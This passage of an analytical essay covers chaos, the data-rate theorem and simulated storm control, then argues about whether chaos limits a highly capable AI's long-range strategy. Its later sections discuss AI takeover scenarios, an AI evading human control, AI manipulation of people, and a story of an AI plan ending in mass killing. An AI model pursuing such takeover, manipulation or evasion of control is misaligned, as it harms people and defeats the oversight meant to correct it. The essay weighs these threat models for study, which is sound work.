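This result is called the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a general version for systems without noise, and Nair and Evans with an equivalent version for noisy systems, where the goal is to keep the average squared deviation finite. Both versions concern linear systems, in which deviations grow by the same factor whatever their size. For nonlinear systems, which include all chaotic ones, the same formula gives the minimum data rate for holding the system at an equilibrium, but controlling it from any starting state is a different and harder problem.

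The minimum data rate can be low. Holding the logistic map at x* takes log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits per step. Correcting a single deviation that doubles daily takes one bit a day, which could record whether the system is to the left or right of its target. The minimum rate only stops the deviation from growing indefinitely, and keeping it small in a noisy system takes more. Observers can send fewer messages by staying silent until the deviation nears its limit, as in *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014), but for a system with one variable, this scheme needs the same minimum data rate in the long run.

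A simulator can't supply these bits, because they describe the state of the actual system. A rollout that starts from yesterday's measurements contains only what the planner knew yesterday and the simulator's rules. Running a thousand more adds no facts about what has happened since. This is true however capable the planner is, so it also matters in disputes about superintelligence.

A good simulator still makes each observation more useful, because it can combine today's measurements with earlier ones and calculate which push to make. If the planner is unsure how fast deviations grow, the interval widens more at each step, so the planner needs more bits. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the theorem to this case.

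### Keeping Lorenz's model in one wing

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested whether a controller with imperfect measurements could stop Lorenz's three-equation system from switching between its two wings. One run of the equations represented the real system. The controller received only noisy observations of this run, once every eight time steps, and combined them with a three-member ensemble to estimate the current state.

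After each observation, the controller ran the ensemble forward for about four circuits of the attractor. If any member switched wings, the controller used the difference between that member and one that stayed to choose the direction of its pushes. It then pushed nature slightly at each of the seven steps before the next observation. Pushes in random directions didn't work.

With all three variables observed and pushed, the controller's success depended on the size of the pushes:

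| Size of each push | Runs that stayed in one wing, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

Each run lasted 80 units of model time. The controller's estimate of the state had a typical error of 0.32, which by the logarithmic law grows to the width of the attractor in about five units. So the controller kept the system in one wing for many times longer than anyone could have predicted its path. It still had to forecast at least about two and a half circuits ahead, because shorter forecasts rarely gave enough warning.

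Miyoshi and Sun emphasise that successful pushes could be as small as 3% of the typical observation error, but this comparison understates the intervention. A push of 0.05 was also about 9% of the distance the system moved in one step, and during an intervention the controller pushed at seven steps out of eight. Steering the atmosphere this way would mean altering a noticeable part of its motion for as long as the danger lasted.

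Better observations didn't always help. When the controller observed only X, its estimate of the state was almost three times worse, yet it succeeded in all 40 runs with pushes of 0.03, 0.05 or 0.1, possibly because a less certain controller has a more varied ensemble, which is more likely to include a member that switches and so provides a warning. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) likewise found that Miyoshi and Sun's method worked only with an artificially widened ensemble, while a newer method didn't need one.

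### From toy models to storms

Attempts to control real storms are older than this theory. In 1961, an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and another then measured weaker winds near the eyewall. Project Stormfury, the American programme that followed, never confirmed that seeding worked. Recent research, much of it in Japan, uses simulations to look for better places to intervene.

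In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small pushes to prevent extremes in a larger toy model that the controller could only partly observe. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) used a weather model with a 5 km grid and an idealised cyclone. Their controller observed the storm every hour, made a one-hour forecast with 100 ensemble members and chose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. Over 72 hours, this weakened the cyclone in five of six versions of the experiment. Removing vapour worked best about 250 km from the storm's centre, where drier air reduced the convection that powers the eyewall.

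Because the controller could keep changing its aim, it may need to treat less than 1,000 km² at a time, compared with about 100,000 km² in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But it had to remove about 0.5 grams of water per kilogram of air, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. Surface films have come close to that reduction only in ideal conditions. The test also favored the controller by giving it the same model that produced the "real" cyclone and accurate measurements at every second grid point. Sawada and colleagues present the work as a way to search for interventions, not as evidence that cyclones are controllable.

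*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) reports that, in simulations based on real weather, pushes high in the atmosphere had little effect and very large pushes sometimes crashed the simulation. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes diverting storms with small, well-timed pushes, which it calls "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", but tests the idea only on a toy model. It describes searching for the best pushes in a full atmospheric model as computationally impractical.

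AI weather models can do that search with much less computation. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast to design interventions against 219 episodes of extreme rain in 2022. Each intervention changed temperature and wind once, one 12-hour forecast step ahead. They cut rainfall in the target area by an average of 31 to 85%, depending on their strength. Some of the rain fell on neighbouring areas instead, which is physically realistic but would be a serious political problem. An adversarial attack on the model cut the rain by 95%, but in some cases the water vanished.

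When Ueyama and colleagues applied the same pushes in GraphCast, rainfall also decreased in example cases from India and Brazil, and partly in one from Japan. They haven't yet tried a physics-based model, where the pushes might quickly die away. That test is important because GenCast and GraphCast both failed to reproduce realistic growth of tiny errors in Selz and Craig's experiments, so they may also be wrong about the effects of small pushes.

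A local intervention also has to contend with the rest of the atmosphere. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, estimated how long devices in one region can keep the weather there close to a chosen course:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ) e_in / (b e_out)]

Here γ is the rate at which the devices reduce deviations inside the region, λ is the rate at which deviations grow outside it, and b is the strength of the connection between the two areas. The starting deviations from the chosen course are e_in inside the region and e_out outside it. Because γ is inside the logarithm, making the devices ten times as strong extends control by at most 2.3 Lyapunov times, or a little over three days if deviations outside double every day.

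In Sawada's simulations of a chaotic pattern on a 256 × 256 grid, devices covering the whole grid could control the pattern if they were strong enough and close enough together. When only the target region had devices, deviations soon flowed in from outside and grew. Sawada concludes that controllers should choose a course that differs from the natural one only inside the target region, and keep switching to a new course as conditions change.

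### When correction isn't enough

A late measurement has the same effect as a longer interval between corrections. If the measurement arrives after a delay d, the deviation has grown by a further factor of e^(λd). The simplest rule for the logistic map makes the push a constant times the measured deviation, as in *Improved control of delayed measured systems*. With measurements one step old, this rule works for growth factors up to 2, so it can hold x*, where the factor is 1.8. With measurements two steps old, the limit falls to 1.5 and the rule fails at x*. A simulator can help by predicting the present state from the old measurement and the pushes made since, although the measurement's error will also have grown during the delay.

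A weak device can correct only small deviations. If a deviation doubles at each step and the largest available push is U, any deviation bigger than U can't be corrected, because it grows by more than the push can remove. A laboratory operator can wait for the system to drift back within range on its own, but people in the path of a cyclone can't wait.

Some measurements leave out what the controller needs to know. Miyoshi and Sun's controller could work with X alone or Y alone, but not Z alone, because Z has the same values in both wings and a controller that measures only Z can't tell which one the system is in. In human affairs, the best-informed controller may be someone close by, like the mother in the Fragile Families interviews who stopped her son from working in the basement.

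Other people may also work against the planner's corrections. Suppose deviations double at each step, and an opponent can add a push of size W just after the planner has acted. That push grows to 2W by the next step, so the planner must be able to push at least twice as hard as the opponent to hold the system in place. Avoiding a single bad outcome can take less force. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), corrections of at most 0.055 kept a version of Lorenz's system out of an unwanted state despite random disturbances of up to 0.080, because the system's own motion helped keep it out of that state. But a rival firm or a hostile state, unlike random noise, would study the controller's rule and look for its weak points.

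Finally, some actions allow no correction. A government can revise a carbon price every five years, which is frequent enough if the errors it needs to correct grow slowly over that time, but it can't take back a species it has released into the wild. The last row of the table applies to irreversible actions like this, unless the planner can first try the action on a small scale or choose a version that is easier to reverse.

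## What the limits imply for highly capable AI

Chaos limits how far ahead any planner can predict, however capable. Some people who study AI therefore expect intelligence far beyond the human level to add little to long-range strategy. Others reply that such an AI could outmanoeuvre people without predicting further ahead than chaos allows.

### Short tasks and long strategies

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) set out the first view in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They separate short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term ones, such as a company's strategy for the next decade. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

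Barak and Edelman mainly argue that greater skill at processing information adds less as the time horizon gets longer, because past the prediction horizon even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They think companies and countries have such horizons because both involve so many people who are hard to predict. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

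They direct this argument at the fear that people will lose control of AI. They argue that this would require a powerful AI with long-term goals, and several key fields in which only AIs with such goals are powerful. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the second. People facing such a system would have short-term AI to write their software and secure their computers.

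Barak and Edelman imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI advisers competing against one run entirely by AI. The advisers can explain each suggestion in terms that people can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive's strategy might have no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only a huge tree of possible moves can justify. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work well outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable.

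Later progress partly fits this picture. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contrasts AI's success at proving mathematical conjectures with open, real-world problems, where it predicts diminishing returns from extra reasoning. But "short-term" can describe either how long the work takes or how easily someone can check the result. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work. A proof can take people decades to find and still be easy to check. AI's success with proofs therefore suggests that its performance depends on whether someone can check the result rather than on how long the work takes.

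The length of task that AI can manage has also grown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites evidence that AI could match good programmers on tasks of a few hours, while people were still better on longer ones. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the human lead on longer tasks was evidently not due to chaos.

### The Swedish test scores

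Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, grouped by later occupation. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
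| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. The leaders in the table score far lower than that, and lower than doctors, whose decisions have a shorter horizon.

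But chief executives of larger companies score higher, and those at the largest companies score almost as high as lawyers. Barak and Edelman count the number of people a decision involves as part of its horizon, so their theory gives no reason to expect scores to rise with company size.

A modest average is also compatible with returns that don't diminish. Suppose leadership depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and each extra unit of any trait helps as much as the last. If boards always chose the best person in a thousand, the leaders' average intelligence would be only 3.37/√16, or 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to the figure for the largest companies. The number 16 is contrived to fit, but the example shows that the scores can't be used to distinguish diminishing returns from a job that also requires many other traits. The scale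 also stops two standard deviations above average, so it provides no information about minds far outside the human range.

Heninger and Johnson similarly argue in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that if companies have to trade intelligence against another trait, such as charisma, that alone could explain the Swedish data. They also correct the theory by arguing that, although chaos reduces the benefit of each further gain in intelligence, reaching the best possible performance may still take great skill because good rules of thumb are hard to find. They conclude that Barak and Edelman have given reasons to expect a smaller gap between AI and people, but not a gap close to zero. They think it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

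A small advantage in accuracy matters more over many decisions than over a few. Suppose an AI is right 52% of the time and its rival 50%. Over 1,000 equally important decisions, the AI has about an 81% chance of finishing ahead. Over ten, its chance is only 54%, counting a tie as half a win. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger for rare strategic choices than for trading or negotiation, where small advantages add up.

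### Ceilings on predicting people

Heninger and Johnson's own argument concerns a superintelligence with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such a system could have little advantage over people at a task because the task is too easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is too hard for anyone, like predicting a pinball many bounces ahead. They suggest that predicting a particular person may sometimes be too hard for anyone. The steps of this argument have very different support:

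| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Small starting errors eventually ruin detailed predictions of a chaotic system | Mathematical results for well-understood systems |
| Single neurons, small networks and sense organs can be chaotic | Observations, which also include non-chaotic behaviour |
| Chaos in the brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects behaviour | Conjecture |
| Some important human behaviour is inherently unpredictable | Judged "likely" |
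| Nobody can emulate the future behaviour of a particular brain | Follows if chaos amplifies uncertainty at every scale |
| Even a superintelligence would be only moderately good at manipulating people | Judged "plausible" |

The evidence is weakest on whether chaos in neurons affects behaviour. Electrical recordings of whole brains are unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell whether the cause is chaos or noise. Heninger and Johnson put the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons at less than a second. If that chaos affects behaviour, even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original.

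The copy might still behave in character, just as a weather model can produce a realistic August after it can no longer predict the actual one. Heninger and Johnson accept this possibility but warn that the range of possible behaviour could be very large and could itself change chaotically. They also suggest that people who expect human-level AI because a computer could emulate a brain should be less confident. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gave a good answer to this, arguing that whatever allows people to travel to the Moon must work systematically, and that chaos can't contribute anything useful that a random number generator couldn't. AI developers have since built very capable systems without emulating a brain.

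Even if an AI could not emulate people, it could manipulate them in other ways. The argument about manipulation begins with an AI that tries many messages on an emulated copy of its target and sends the one that works best. But if a better message raises the response rate among a million readers from 1% to 2%, the manipulator wins over 10,000 more people without predicting how any one of them will respond. In a conversation, the manipulator can also change course after each reply. Another commenter observed that people already manipulate one another without emulation.

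Chaos might instead limit how long a manipulator's influence lasts. If a person's mind drifts unpredictably, the manipulator has to stay in contact. One commenter suggested that a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear the effect, though this would help only people who realised they needed one.

Heninger and Johnson propose looking at the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, a check they had not carried out. It would show what human manipulators can do, but not the most an AI could do. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either forecasting or persuasion. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have disproved both predictions or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, since the best AI systems have matched professionals but not surpassed them.

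### What more computing buys

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science enormously but thinks chaos will limit what it can predict. He proposes estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each field, meaning how much additional intelligence would help, as economists do for labour or land. He lists five limits on those returns: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from people, and physical laws. As an example of intrinsic complexity, he writes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

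A rough calculation supports Amodei. Suppose a simulator divides space into boxes. Halving their width takes about 16 times as much computing, because there are twice as many boxes in each of three directions and the time steps must be half as long. If each halving halves the error, a millionfold increase in computing allows five halvings, which extends the forecast by five days in a system whose errors double daily. Amodei adds that measurement errors may reduce the gain further.

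He also suspects that an economy is a bit like a chaotic system, and that people have to manage its complexity mostly in a decentralised way. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to know enough to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. This dispute is as much about missing data as about chaos. Collecting more facts about customers won't make a distant recession predictable if the economy amplifies small errors.

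Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many limits over time, for example by designing new experiments or building better instruments, but not around physical laws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly says that an AI is unlikely to break a limit such as the one on predicting chaotic systems, and more likely to find a way to make the limit's assumptions false. For example, a double pendulum's free motion is chaotic, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright, which makes its position easy to predict.

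### Winning without predicting

Chaos does not make ambitious plans impossible, since people have reached the Moon and learned to survive in Antarctica. Both efforts should have failed if chaos is common and such plans need long-range prediction. Barak and Edelman's weaker claim could still hold, because people may already have found most of the regularities worth using.

Nobody has shown that they have. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. Biologists took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He thinks hundreds of such discoveries may be waiting, and that enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast.

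*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) makes the same point about forecasting. Prediction has limits, but people aren't necessarily close to them, and superforecasters' long lead over ordinary participants suggests that most people aren't. Human mental simulations typically involve about three causes and six steps. One professor used three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less skilled experts named only two variables and ran no simulation. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive plants more ruthlessly than it did.

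Sotala infers that an AI could do better by tracking many more causes and correcting its model after each mistake. This is reasonable, but a single success chosen after the outcome was known is weak evidence for it, and thousands of extra variables added little predictive accuracy in the Fragile Families Challenge.

An AI can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable steps. Heninger and Johnson describe a story they had heard but never found in writing, in which an AI says something to change a listener's tone of voice. This starts a chain of events that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. Chaos makes that plan ridiculous, and a capable planner would reject it for that reason. A plan of ten steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time. If the planner can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the plan succeeds 90% of the time.

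Heninger and Johnson expect intelligent planners to prefer less chaotic arrangements because they are easier to predict. They cite the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. A reader of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* commented that control usually consists of avoiding situations that call for genius.

Frequent correction can then replace much of the remaining foresight, but the data-rate theorem implies that it needs a steady supply of observations. Opponents can use feedback too. One commenter argued that people with faster feedback could cancel an AI's interventions even if they were much less intelligent than the AI, and could make some decisions at random so that it couldn't anticipate them.

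The AI may well be the faster side in such a contest. If deviations double daily, a company whose board meets weekly lets them grow 128-fold between corrections, while an AI that acts daily lets them only double. Barak and Edelman compare the foresight of two companies, so they leave out the time a human chief executive needs to understand and approve each decision. They do mention that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything.

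An AI only needs to do better than its rivals, who face the same prediction horizon. Another comment describes a hypothetical AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually able people working together at a hundred times human speed. It could not predict next year's weather, but it would have an enormous advantage over humanity.

Serious harm does not always require strategy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes technical ability from strategic competence, the ability to anticipate opponents and adapt when a plan fails. An AI would need both to evade human control for a long period, but it could make an error with large consequences without planning against anyone. A limit on long-range strategy therefore gives some reason to doubt elaborate takeover plots, but little reassurance about accidents or fast attacks.

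### Whether reality teaches every system the same skills

Chaos limits what an AI can predict but not what it can learn from experience. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that many kinds of experience teach the same skills. He describes good capabilities as "something like an attractor well" because different kinds of training all reward accurate and useful thinking. The simple logic behind such thinking applies across subjects, much as arithmetic applies to both apples and money.

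Soares sees no similar force acting on an AI's goals. Beliefs that don't match reality lead to failure, but a system can pursue almost any goal competently. He therefore expects capabilities to generalise further than alignment, the match between an AI's goals and what its developers intended. He compares this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproduction but produced people who invented condoms. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will learn on their own rather than under supervision.

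If Soares is right about capabilities, an AI trained on many short tasks could become good at long-range strategy without practising it. He points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. But the engineers got constant feedback. They tested engines on the ground, flew earlier missions and corrected the spacecraft's course on the way. So although the Moon landing is good evidence that general ability transfers to new problems, it is much weaker evidence when those problems provide no feedback.

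Human experts show how much feedback matters. In a 1992 list that Sotala reproduces, the psychologist James Shanteau classed weather forecasters, test pilots, accountants and chess masters as good performers, and intelligence analysts, stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists as poor ones. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. Feedback may not explain the whole difference, since share prices would be hard to predict even with perfect feedback.

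For long-range strategy, reality provides feedback very slowly. Suppose one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. To tell them apart by the standard of the tutoring trial, a planner needs

n per strategy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

Collecting 385 results one after another takes just over a year if each result takes a day, and 3,850 years if each takes ten years. Thousands of companies could try the strategies in parallel, but they would all be affected by the same wars and recessions, so their results wouldn't be independent.

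Agreement among AI systems can't replace this feedback. AIs trained in the same simulator could all learn its mistakes, much as the best models in the Dutch births challenge failed to identify many of the same parents.

### What simulation can train and what stays untested

A simulator can supply practice much faster than reality. Barak and Edelman explain why long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error without one. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent reaches the reward in 60% of attempts at a 10-step task but only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task. A simulator lets the agent return to an earlier point and try another action, as a learner can in chess but not in the real world.

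An agent can therefore practise general skills for uncertain conditions, such as keeping reserves, noticing early that a plan is failing and preferring reversible actions. These skills are useful in many possible futures, so the simulator doesn't have to predict which one will happen. The agent can also test them against real events within days or months. For this part of planning, Soares's claim that different kinds of training teach the same lessons is quite plausible.

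Simulation is a much less plausible way to learn to judge how a society will respond over decades to a policy it has never tried. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) sets out the sceptics' view that such problems differ from ordinary statistical ones in more than their noise, because their goals are often unclear, their causes hidden, and the strategy itself changes the outcome. A simulator can produce an answer, and an agent can learn to give that answer every time, but nobody finds out for decades whether it was right. Testing on past decades helps a little, but there are few independent cases, and a modern AI has already been trained on how they turned out.

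An AI may also be unable to tell how far ahead it can predict reliably. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) combines chaos with the logical limits on what a system can prove, and argues that no agent with finite precision can, in general, determine its own maximum prediction horizon. Good estimates are still possible in particular cases, such as the weather, but researchers needed several models to make them because a single model can give the wrong horizon.

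People have the same difficulty with plans that last for decades. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that individuals tend to underestimate how long projects take and to prefer early rewards, but that institutions extend planning over centuries through precedent and norms. The paper treats it as an open question whether AI can reason over such periods or only process longer inputs. An AI could keep records and revise its plans as courts and ministries do, but it would still have to wait for the results.
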